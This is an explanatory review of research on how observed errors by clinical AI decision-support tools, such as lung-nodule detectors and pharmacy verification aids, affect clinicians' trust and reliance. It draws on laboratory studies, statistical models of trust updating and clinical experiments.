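# How observed model errors shape clinicians' trust in AI decision support

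## Trust, reliance and error in clinical AI: what the terms mean and how they are measured

AI decision support is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, risk score, alert or treatment suggestion and leaves the decision to the clinician. Hospitals use it to mark suspicious spots on scans, warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and suggest drug doses. All such systems make mistakes, and clinicians see some of them. Researchers who study trust in clinical AI examine what clinicians think of a system after seeing its mistakes, and what they do with its next piece of advice.

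Suppose a radiologist reads chest CT scans with a tool that circles possible lung nodules, small spots that are sometimes early cancers. The tool circles a fork in a blood vessel in the first scan, the joint between a rib and the breastbone in the second, and another fork in the third. The radiologist checks each circle and finds nothing of concern. In the fourth scan, the tool circles a real nodule. Whether the radiologist examines it properly depends partly on how they judged the first three circles.

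Nodule detectors commonly mark things that aren't nodules and miss some that are. Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, tested two detectors sold in Japan on scans from 102 patients. The tools averaged 5.28 and 7.97 false positives per scan, often caused by forking vessels, while two radiologists reading the same scans unaided averaged 1.61 and 3.56. The tools found 89.2% and 80.2% of the 353 nodules and masses. Their positive predictive value, the share of marks that were real nodules or masses, was 36.9% and 25.8%. All the patients had confirmed or suspected lung cancer, so this share would probably be lower in routine practice, where there are fewer nodules to find. In *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a trainee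 at a Brisbane hospital that had introduced a tool of this kind said it "was picking up stuff that wasn't nodules".

Researchers use the term "decision support" broadly. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, includes any decision-support system that learns from data instead of only following rules a programmer wrote. US law is narrower and exempts only some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. One condition, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's summary *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so that they need not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, according to another law firm's summary, Cooley's *Automation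 Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), so a nodule detector still counts as a device in the United States.

### Trust and reliance

Much of this research takes its idea of trust from two older works. The first, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), is about people at work. It defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the other. The paper distinguishes this willingness from actually taking a risk. It also distinguishes trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a manager would punish any betrayal. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees willing to bring him any.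 Similarly, a nurse may act on every alert because the protocol requires it, without trusting the alerts.

Mayer and colleagues were describing trust in a party with a will of its own. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, extended the idea to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In this account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention may or may not lead to the act of reliance. Many factors can intervene between trust and reliance, including workload, confidence in one's own skill, and a machine that takes more effort to use than it saves.

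The two works differ on whether trust is a willingness or the attitude behind it. This difference matters little for clinical purposes, where trust can be defined as a clinician's willingness to depend on the system when it could be wrong. Reliance is whether the clinician accepts, changes, ignores or overrides the system's advice.

Lee and See also say that trust can rest on performance (what the machine does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). People infer one from another, for instance guessing how a machine works from its results. Trust that rests on a single basis can be fragile, and a radiologist who sees only the circles a tool draws has little besides performance to go on.

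Calibrated trust matches how often, and on which cases, the system is right. Lee and See give industrial examples of too much and too little trust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. In clinical work, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Researchers also call over-reliance automation bias when the cause is undue deference to the machine.

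A single group of clinicians can do both. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 68 nurses and physicians a series of written cases, each with an AI recommendation that was either correct or deliberately wrong. The clinicians' decisions were as follows.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
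|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance: 568 | Under-reliance: 112 |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: 374 | Appropriate rejection: 374 |

The participants followed half of the wrong advice, although they rated it as less trustworthy, and rejected about one in six of the correct recommendations. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, which slightly inflates the rejections in the right-hand column. More trust would have helped when the advice was correct (top row) and done harm when it was wrong (bottom row).

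Well-placed trust also depends on the output. Most of the circles drawn by the better of Watanabe and colleagues' two tools were false, so it was reasonable to doubt any single circle. But the tool found nearly nine in ten nodules, so clinicians who routinely skipped the circles would have missed the benefit of a good detector. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for how far trust is tied to one function of a machine, or one moment, rather than to the whole machine. They also describe the "resolution" of trust, which is poor when large differences in what machines can do produce only small differences in trust.

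### Errors that clinicians see and errors they miss

An observed error is one that the clinician recognises or hears about. Many errors go unnoticed, and these cannot change the clinician's opinion of the system.

Radiologists can notice false positives more easily than false negatives. If the software circles a spot where there is no nodule, the radiologist who checks it can usually see the mistake immediately. A missed nodule comes to light only if the radiologist finds it unaided or somebody reviews the scan later. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, a radiographer described such misses: "things haven't been picked up that were positive when you go back and review". Sometimes a radiologist cannot tell whether the software has erred without a second opinion. A radiologist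 in the same evaluation said that in young people the software sometimes flagged the hilar regions, where vessels and airways enter the lungs, on images that the radiologist would otherwise have called normal. The radiologist saved those images and asked a colleague to look at them.

A clinician's error history, the record of right and wrong outputs they have seen from one system, can therefore differ considerably from the system's true record. It will tend to overrepresent false alarms and underrepresent misses. A tool that misses many nodules may well look better to radiologists than one that finds nearly all of them but also marks too many false ones. The history can also include correct advice that the clinician wrongly dismissed as an error.

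An expectation violation occurs when a system performs worse than the clinician had been led to expect, which can happen even with a good system. Suppose a radiologist hears that a tool "finds 89% of nodules" and takes this to mean that about nine in ten of the circles it draws will mark real nodules. If only a little over a third are real on the first morning, the radiologist will be disappointed, even though the tool is performing as its test results predict. A colleague who had been told to expect five false circles per scan would have no reason to be surprised. Clinicians who see errors may respond with algorithm aversion, which means avoiding an algorithm after watching it err, even when it does better than the human alternative.

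### What "transparency" covers

People who call for transparency in medical AI often want different things. For *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Nine brought up transparency, by which they meant knowing who made a system and how, how it reaches its conclusions, and what might make it malfunction. The US FDA's *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) uses the term more broadly: effective transparency means that information which could affect risks and patient outcomes reaches everyone who deals with the device.

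At least four practices fit under that heading. An explanation gives the reasons for the system's output for a particular patient. It may be a heatmap over the part of the image that most influenced the output, a list of features such as size and a ragged edge, or a written rationale. Performance disclosure describes how accurate the system is in general or where it is known to fail. For the better of the two Japanese detectors, a disclosure might say that it finds 89% of nodules, makes about five false circles a scan and is weaker on nodules near the centre of the lungs. A confidence display shows the system's own estimate of the probability that it is right on the current case. That estimate can be wrong, and a system that displays 95% on cases where it is right 60% of the time will mislead people who read it carefully.

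The remaining practice takes place after a system has failed, when its maker or the hospital can tell clinicians what went wrong, why, and what has changed since. Unlike the others, it reaches people whose trust the error may already have damaged.

In Lee and See's terms, explanations inform clinicians about a system's process, while disclosure and confidence displays inform them about its performance. There is no reason to assume that one can replace another, but researchers have studied them very unevenly. Among the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 19 examined explanations, two examined displays of the system's certainty, and one found that sharing performance figures raised trust. There is also little groundwork for explaining failures after they happen. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review (a survey that maps a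 field without pooling its results), covered 140 studies and found six that proposed measures such as recording when and how AI influenced a decision. Failures are hard to reconstruct without such records.

### Measuring trust and reliance

The same review gives the best count of how researchers measure trust. Of its 140 studies, published between January 2015 and October 2025, 57 measured trust explicitly. Of these, 41 used self-report, 19 used interviews or other qualitative methods, 17 observed behaviour, and only six used some measure of calibration. Some studies used more than one method. Strong and colleagues conclude that this literature cannot show how far, or in which direction, clinicians' stated trust departs from their actual reliance.

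Researchers usually measure self-reported trust with a rating scale. Choudhury and colleagues asked participants after each recommendation how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it, each from 1 to 7, and averaged the answers. Scales like this are easy to administer and can be repeated for each case, but a high score doesn't show whether the trust is warranted. *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence*, a survey of nurses, used a scale that includes the item "I would rely on AI without hesitation". Strong agreement counts as the highest level of trust on that item, but it is also a fair description of over-reliance.

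Measured trust in the same tool also depends on how the question is worded. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists about software that looks for bleeding in the brain, found that 50.8% agreed that they trusted the tool when it matched their own reading, but only 3.1% agreed that they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* presents a newer questionnaire that scores trust and distrust separately. The questionnaire tracked reliance more closely than a generic scale for trust in technology, but the paper lists testing in clinical settings as future work.

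Behavioural measures record what people do. The simplest are the acceptance rate and its complement, the override rate. In Jackson and colleagues' review, 18 studies measured clinicians' actions, and eight of them used plain agreement between clinician and system. Agreement can overstate reliance, because it includes doctors who would have reached the same diagnosis alone. To address this, five of the studies asked for a judgement before showing the advice and then counted how often people switched. For quantities such as a drug dose, researchers can calculate the weight on advice, which is the change the clinician made divided by the change the system proposed. A doctor who plans 10 mg, sees a suggestion of 20 mg and prescribes 14 mg has given the advice a weight of 0.4. The weight can't be calculated when the first judgement matches the advice, because the proposed change is zero. Asking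 for a first judgement also adds a step that may not exist on a busy ward.

Acceptance rates don't distinguish between accepting correct recommendations and accepting wrong ones. In the table, Choudhury and colleagues' participants accepted 942 of 1,428 recommendations, or 66%. A group that accepted all 680 correct recommendations and 262 of the 748 wrong ones would have had the same rate but been safer. Similarly, a high override rate in a hospital may mean that clinicians ignore good alerts, or that most of the alerts are bad and clinicians are right to dismiss them.

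Calibration measures deal with this by counting reliance on right advice and on wrong advice separately, which requires the researcher to know which advice was right. That is easy in a vignette study, where clinicians judge written or imaged cases and the researcher can plant the errors. It is much harder with live patients, whose diagnosis may stay uncertain for weeks or permanently. But vignette studies can use unrealistic error rates. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, just over half of the recommendations were wrong, a rate few hospitals would accept in a working product, and people may be more suspicious of such a system than of one that errs occasionally. Calibration also needs a target, and *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of three decades of work, reports no consensus on how to quantify the level of clinician trust that would yield the best decisions.

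The main gap in research on observed errors is the lack of studies over time, because a single rating cannot show a fall in trust. Of the 45 studies Jackson and colleagues examined, one followed AI-assisted decisions over time, two took place in real clinical settings, and twelve used simulated systems whose advice the researchers controlled. Only five measured attitudes, actions and performance together, so studies reporting that doctors did better or worse with a system usually cannot show whether trust affected the result.

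### Three claims about observed errors

The evidence on clinicians and AI errors bears on three claims, which people in the field often run together.

*Trust follows visible performance more than explanations.* The interviews by Chupetlovska and colleagues are consistent with this: 17 of the 18 radiologists named accuracy or reliability as a key factor in trust, while nine named transparency. But interviews show what radiologists believe affects their trust, which may differ from what does. A proper test would vary accuracy and explanation independently and measure how each affects trust and reliance. It would also need to account for persuasive explanations making a system look more accurate than it is.

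One claim is that trust falls when a system does worse than expected. Testing it requires measuring trust before and after an error, and having some measure of what clinicians expected beforehand. Strong and colleagues cite two studies in which trust dropped sharply after people saw errors, even though the system was performing within expected bounds. If that result holds generally, the claim is too narrow, because errors would reduce trust even when the system performs as expected.

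*Openness about how the system behaves limits the fall in trust after an error.* A warning given before the error may work differently from an apology given afterwards. When clinicians have trusted a tool more than it deserves, seeing an error gives them useful information, and openness that limits the fall in trust could leave them accepting bad advice. To tell a helpful effect from a harmful one, a study has to count responses to correct and incorrect advice separately, as 13 of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review did.

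## How trust responds to an error: models and laboratory studies

To judge whether trust has fallen too far after an error, we need to know how far it should fall. A standard statistical method gives an answer by treating trust as an estimate of how often the system is right and revising that estimate after every case. Psychologists who study automation use the same mathematics to predict how people's trust will change, so its results can be compared directly with what people do in the laboratory.

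### A benchmark for how far trust should fall

The weight a clinician gives to a claim that a system is 95% accurate can be expressed as a number of imaginary cases. If the weight is 20 cases, the clinician starts as if they had already watched the system get 19 of 20 patients right. Each real case is then added to the tally. If the system gets the next four cases right and the two after that wrong, the tally becomes 23 right out of 26, and the clinician's estimate of its accuracy falls from 0.95 to about 0.88. Choudhury and colleagues opened their experiment with this sequence of four correct recommendations followed by two wrong ones.

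In general, a clinician who starts with *a* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures, and then sees *s* real successes and *f* real failures, should arrive at this estimate:

(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*)

The formula is the average of a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each accuracy between 0 and 1 is, given the tally. The curve narrows as cases accumulate, so each new case moves the estimate less than the one before.

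The same six cases can leave clinicians in quite different places.

| Clinician | Starting tally | Tally after 4 right and 2 wrong | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the claim the weight of 20 cases | 19 of 20 | 23 of 26 | 0.88 |
| Gives the claim the weight of 2 cases | 1.9 of 2 | 5.9 of 8 | 0.74 |
| Gives the claim the weight of 20 cases, but counts each error three times | 19 of 20 | 23 of 30 | 0.77 |

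The clinician in the second row is being reasonable, since someone who puts little faith in a manufacturer's figure should let six real cases outweigh it. The clinician in the third row overreacts to errors but ends up in nearly the same place, so a single trust rating taken after two errors cannot distinguish a sceptic from someone who overreacts. A longer run of cases can, because the sceptic's estimate will approach the system's true accuracy, while the estimate of someone who counts each error three times will stay below it. For a system that is right 90% of the time, that lower estimate settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75.

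Two errors in six cases are some reason to doubt a claim of 95% accuracy, because a system that accurate would make two or more errors in its first six cases only about 3% of the time. One early error is much weaker evidence. A system that is right 90% of the time has about a 65% chance of making at least one error in its first ten cases. If 30 radiologists each tried such a system on ten different scans, about ten would see no errors and about two would see three or more, so luck alone could give them very different opinions of the same product.

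The benchmark also predicts that an error will lower trust by more than a success raises it. When the estimate is *m* and the tally holds *n* cases, a success raises the estimate by (1 − *m*)/(*n* + 1) and an error lowers it by *m*/(*n* + 1). At an estimate of 0.75, an error therefore lowers trust three times as much as a success raises it, and at 0.95, 19 times as much. Successes are more frequent, so the rises and falls balance out over time if the system performs exactly as the clinician expects. The sharp drops that Strong and colleagues cite are therefore not necessarily overreactions. Trust that fails to recover over the following correct cases is a better sign of overreaction.

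The model assumes, for simplicity, that the system's accuracy stays constant, that every case is equally informative, and that the clinician knows which outputs were wrong. Laboratory studies have mostly examined what happens when the first two assumptions fail.

### Trust after each success and failure

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured trust after every trial. In the study, 75 young adults saw a long series of pictures and then took a 40-trial memory test. In each trial, participants picked which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from a decision aid, gave a final answer, learned whether that answer was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

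| Participant's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Errors moved trust two and a half to three times as far as successes did in otherwise matching trials. The researchers call this "negativity bias" and count it as a property of people's trust. The size of the gap does not show that anyone overreacted, though, because the benchmark predicts about the same ratio for a person whose estimate is between 0.7 and 0.75. After the last trial, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 in the groups whose aids were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Those ratings put the aids in the correct order, but they can't show whether trust was too low, since a rating of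 57 out of 100 is not the same as a belief that the aid is right 57% of the time.

Trust departed more clearly from the benchmark when the aid was equally wrong but the circumstances differed. Participants who started with the right answer and kept it lost 3.7 points of trust when the aid was wrong, while those who abandoned a right answer for the aid's wrong one lost 5.0. Both errors carry the same information about how often the aid fails, but participants held the second more strongly against it, which psychologists call outcome bias. In a radiology department, this would mean that a radiologist loses less trust in a nodule detector after dismissing a false circle than after ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan because of one.

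The change in trust also depended on whether the participant's own first answer was right. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when that answer had been wrong and by 1.2 when it had been right. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when the first answer had been right and by 4.2 when it had been wrong, although that difference was only marginally significant.

These participants saw up to 12 errors in 40 trials. In older experiments errors were rare, but trust still fell sharply. Yang and colleagues describe a 1992 study by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked and dropped after each of its two faults. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave people an aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated control system, and found that failures affected trust, complacency and automation bias more than correct recommendations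 did. An error can therefore help by making people check the next recommendation more carefully.

Average trust curves hide differences between people. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) grouped participants by how their trust changed and found that some did not follow the benchmark's pattern at all. A model predicted a person's type from personal characteristics with 70% accuracy.

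### Algorithm aversion and its possible causes

The best-known evidence that people overreact to machine errors comes from the five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 people predicted how well business students had done on their course, based on the students' applications. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own with feedback, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

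People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it, although its forecasts were more accurate than people's. They rated their confidence in the model at about 2.5 or 2.6 on average on a five-point scale, against 3.0 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves. Across all five experiments, 610 of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. In a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers, people made nearly twice as much error as the model, and seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it.

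It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model. In one of the airline experiments, people who had seen no forecasts expected it to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. Participants who lost confidence in the model went wrong by not holding themselves to the same standard. If they had, they would have lowered their confidence in both and still rated the model higher. In the first experiment, participants who saw both sets of forecasts ended up about equally confident in each, and across the studies most people who were equally confident in the two chose the human.

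It is less certain why people do this. A common suggestion is that they believe machines should be nearly perfect and so treat any error as a malfunction. This belief is called the perfect automation schema. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* offers it as a possible reason why people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note that earlier studies supported the schema but more recent ones have contradicted it. Dietvorst and colleagues' results support it only in part. Their participants expected far too much of the model, but even among those who thought the model more likely than themselves to make perfect forecasts, people who had seen it err were less likely to bet on it than people who had not (55% against 63%).

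A related explanation is that expectation violations do extra damage. The benchmark already allows for some of this, since an error lowers trust more when the starting estimate is high. But it also implies that a higher promise leaves trust higher after the same errors. With the claim weighted as 20 cases, a clinician told "95%" ends up at 0.88 after four successes and two errors, and one told "75%" ends up at 0.73. A strong expectation-violation effect would reverse that order, so the clinician promised 95% would end up with less trust. Testing this requires giving people different promises and then showing them identical errors, which Dietvorst and colleagues did not do. In one airline experiment, participants who had seen the model rated its performance against their expectations at 2.99 on average, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale. This result fits the theory poorly, although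 people may misremember what they expected, and seeing the model reduced confidence only slightly in that experiment.

People may also think that a machine will repeat an error that a colleague might make only once. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice.

Errors on easy cases seem to be especially damaging to trust. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people look for targets with the help of an aid that erred either only on difficult trials or on easy ones as well. Participants who saw easy errors trusted the aid less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they needed it most, and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. Inferring that an aid that fails on easy cases will also fail on hard ones would be sound for a human colleague, since a doctor who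 misreads a simple X-ray will probably misread a hard one. The inference is less sound for software, which can fail on things people find trivial and succeed on things they find hard. For example, a nodule detector that circles the joint between a rib and the breastbone has made a mistake a radiologist would find elementary, but that mistake is weak evidence of how well it finds small nodules.

People may judge algorithms' errors more harshly partly because algorithms are new. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) described a college admissions process in which either a human officer or an algorithm had missed 16 of 30 students who went on to drop out. When human officers were presented as the normal method, people rated the algorithm's errors 5.01 for seriousness and concern on a six-point scale, against 4.23 for the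 same errors by a human. When algorithms were presented as the normal method, in use for ten years and widespread in the field, the ratings were closer, at 4.91 and 4.60. If this carries over to hospitals, staff might lose more trust in a newly installed tool than in one they have used for a decade after the same error.

### Evidence that people prefer algorithms

Other experiments have found the opposite of aversion, which Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) named algorithm appreciation. They gave people identical advice on tasks such as estimating a quantity from a picture, and told them that it came from either an algorithm or a person. Lay participants moved further towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The two results needn't conflict, because Logg and colleagues measured trust before people had seen the algorithm make mistakes, which concerns the benchmark's starting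 tally, while Dietvorst and colleagues measured it afterwards, which concerns the weight people give to errors.

At least one later result does not fit easily with that reconciliation. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, a conference abstract, notes that few advice-taking studies give people enough information to see that an algorithm is good but imperfect. It reports a preregistered experiment that found appreciation under conditions designed to bring out aversion. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and found no systematic preference for the human answers.

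Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people on how consumers respond to AI. They found a small average aversion (a standardised difference of −0.21) that varied considerably with the setting. These studies cover reactions to AI in general, so they don't isolate what happens after an error. Another meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), proposes that people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than humans and see no need to tailor the decision to the individual, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. People could easily see a need to tailor medical decisions, and an observed error undermines the belief that AI is more capable.

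Human errors also reduce trust. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, put 157 people through a simulated session with a course adviser. Participants trusted the adviser less when the adviser made a mistake, even though the final schedule was always correct. Their trust in an AI assistant did not rise when it visibly caught the mistake.

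### When the system gets better or worse

The reliability of real systems can change when manufacturers update them or hospitals use them on new kinds of patients. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, tested how well people's trust follows such changes. Ninety-eight people judged whether each of 300 images contained more blue or more orange, when the split was only 51 to 49, with recommendations from an automated aid. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust after every ten images.

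Trust fell in both groups. In the falling group, it declined after a delay, as expected. In the rising group, it declined steadily even as the aid became perfect. Part of this lag behind the aid's actual accuracy is reasonable, because someone who counted every case equally would have estimated its accuracy at 50% after the first block and only 75% at the end, when it was making no errors. But that estimate would have risen, while participants' trust fell. In a second experiment, the aid started at 70% accuracy, and trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that trust has difficulty recovering once people have used an unreliable system, and that people should not start using a system until it is reasonably accurate.

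The problem with that reading is that participants may not have noticed the improvement. They received no feedback, and with a 51 to 49 split they could seldom see for themselves whether the aid was right. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) found that people don't perceive changes in a robot's reliability as probability would predict. Feedback doesn't seem to solve the problem, however. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, a follow-up that told participants immediately how they had done, found that the aid's initial reliability affected trust, but trust did not follow later changes in reliability.

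People's behaviour tracked changes in the aid's reliability better than their trust ratings did. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the experiment with 80 online participants, who gave an answer before seeing the aid's recommendation and could then change it. Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups. People switched to the aid's answer slightly more often over time when the aid was improving and slightly less often when it was getting worse. Neither trend was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was. People's final accuracy followed the aid's much more clearly. Hospital staff may therefore change how they use the advice even when their trust ratings in a survey stay flat.

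Trust can also recover quickly. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a 2025 study of automated driving, trust fell after the automation's first failure but was rising again ten seconds after the second one ended. A person in a car can see that it is steering properly again, whereas people looking at nearly balanced patches of colour had no such way to check the system. This suggests that how fast trust returns depends partly on how easily people can see that the system is working. Researchers have also tried to repair trust, or to prevent its loss by letting people adjust an algorithm's output, as in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues.

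### How far these results apply to clinicians

Most of these participants were students or online workers doing unfamiliar tasks for a few dollars. Clinicians probably follow the same basic pattern, in which errors lower trust, usually by more than a success raises it, and by an amount that can depend on the error's consequences and on how easy the case looked. The effects probably differ in size, however.

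Expertise is the most obvious difference between clinicians and most laboratory participants, and there is reason to expect it to make clinicians slower to trust a tool. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, correct advice raised trust less among people who already had the right answer, and wrong advice seemed to lower it more. An experienced radiologist usually has the right answer already, so a consultant would gain less trust in a tool from its correct advice than a trainee would. Logg and colleagues found that professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study with a similar finding. They also noticed that participants were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves, and suggest that aversion to algorithms may be stronger among people whose judgement the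 algorithm could replace.

However, experts may be better at telling when a machine is wrong. In Rittenberg and colleagues' experiments, trust followed the aid's actual reliability more closely when people were more confident in their own ability. Confidence is not the same as skill, but a radiologist who immediately recognises that an aid has circled the wrong area knows its errors more accurately than a student guessing at colours in an experiment.

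Clinicians can also accept one recommendation, reject the next and check a third more closely, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues made participants commit to either the model or themselves for every remaining forecast. A clinician who loses trust may therefore check the model more instead of abandoning it. Yang and colleagues' participants completed 40 trials in about nine minutes and learned the result of each one immediately. Clinicians rarely get such immediate feedback, so their trust may be based on far fewer cases than they have seen.

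Prompt feedback on an AI's errors doesn't always make clinicians wary of its advice. In a study by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and lost points for following wrong advice. They still accepted half of the wrong advice, which is hard to reconcile with a strong aversion to systems that err.

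## Experiments that track clinicians' trust over a series of cases

Participants in most of the laboratory studies learned the right answer after every trial, which clinicians seldom do. Researchers who follow clinicians from case to case have varied the feedback they give. Some told participants after each case whether the AI had been right, one team never told them, and another let physicians see only whether their patients recovered. Trust fell in some of these experiments but not in others, and much of the difference probably comes from how easily participants could recognise an error.

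### Trust before and after clinicians learn the answer

In an experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, 68 nurses and physicians each judged 21 written cases. For each case, they accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7 before learning whether it was right. A good decision earned ten points and a bad one lost ten. The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to one series of cases (A) and half to another (B). Each series had ten correct and eleven wrong recommendations, and began with four correct ones followed by two wrong ones.

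Average trust in series A rose from 5.04 at the first case to 5.38 at the fourth, then dropped to 3.56 at the fifth, where the AI made its first error. In series B it was 4.80 at the first case and 3.54 at the fifth. Participants in series A gave their fifth rating before they learned that the recommendation was wrong, and they knew the AI had been right on all four earlier cases. Their trust probably fell because the advice looked implausible for the patient described, which nurses and physicians can often judge without feedback. The difficulty of the case may also have contributed, because participants gave ratings about half a point lower on cases they found hard.

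The AI's error history could affect only later ratings, and those differed between the two series. Average trust on the last case was 3.21 in series A and 4.32 in series B, although each figure partly reflects the case itself. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between cases, the researchers estimated that wrong advice received 0.77 points less trust than correct advice (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.04). They also estimated that trust fell by 0.027 points with each successive case, or about half a point over the whole series. All of that decline came from series A, where trust fell by 0.056 points per case, or about 1.1 points overall. The trend in series B was practically flat.

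Both groups saw the same number of errors and learned of each one immediately, so the number of errors can't explain the difference. The two series described different patients and placed some of the later errors at different points, and only series B had a time limit, of 45 seconds a case. Any of these differences could have contributed. The flat trend in series B is the more surprising result. By the updating benchmark, anyone who began by expecting the AI to be right more often than not should have trusted it less after ten correct recommendations out of 21. The wording of the questions may partly explain why trust didn't fall, because participants rated each recommendation, not the AI as a whole, and a person can think poorly of an AI and still find a particular recommendation convincing.

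Each additional point of trust in one recommendation was associated with 0.27 points more trust in the next. Participants may have carried their impression of the AI from case to case. But Choudhury and colleagues point out that some people tend to give higher ratings throughout, which would produce the same pattern.

Trust ratings given after feedback come closer to showing how an error affects trust. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, collected such ratings from 30 pharmacists in the United States. Each pharmacist compared 100 photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images of the prescribed drugs, while an AI recommended accepting or rejecting each bottle. The AI gave wrong advice on 18 bottles, approving two that contained the wrong drug and rejecting 16 that contained the right one. After each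 decision, the screen showed whether the pharmacist had been right and whether the bottle held the correct drug, so the pharmacist could work out whether the AI had erred. The pharmacist then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100.

Errors lowered the pharmacists' trust more than correct recommendations raised it, as the benchmark predicts, but trust did not collapse over the session. Average trust across all 100 bottles was 70 among pharmacists who saw only the AI's recommendation and 77 among those who also saw a chart of the AI's certainty.

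The pharmacists lost more trust when the AI approved a wrong drug than when it rejected a right one. In Madhavan and colleagues' laboratory task, misses and false alarms had reduced trust by similar amounts, but in a pharmacy a wrong approval can send a patient home with the wrong pills, while a wrong rejection only makes the pharmacist check again. One participant minded the wrong rejections less because AI "should be there as a cautionary tool". The difference between the two types of error was statistically clear only among pharmacists who saw the certainty chart. The chart showed high certainty when the AI approved a wrong drug, and these pharmacists may have judged the mistake more harshly for that reason. Each pharmacist saw only two wrong approvals, however, so the comparison rests on 30 ratings in each group.

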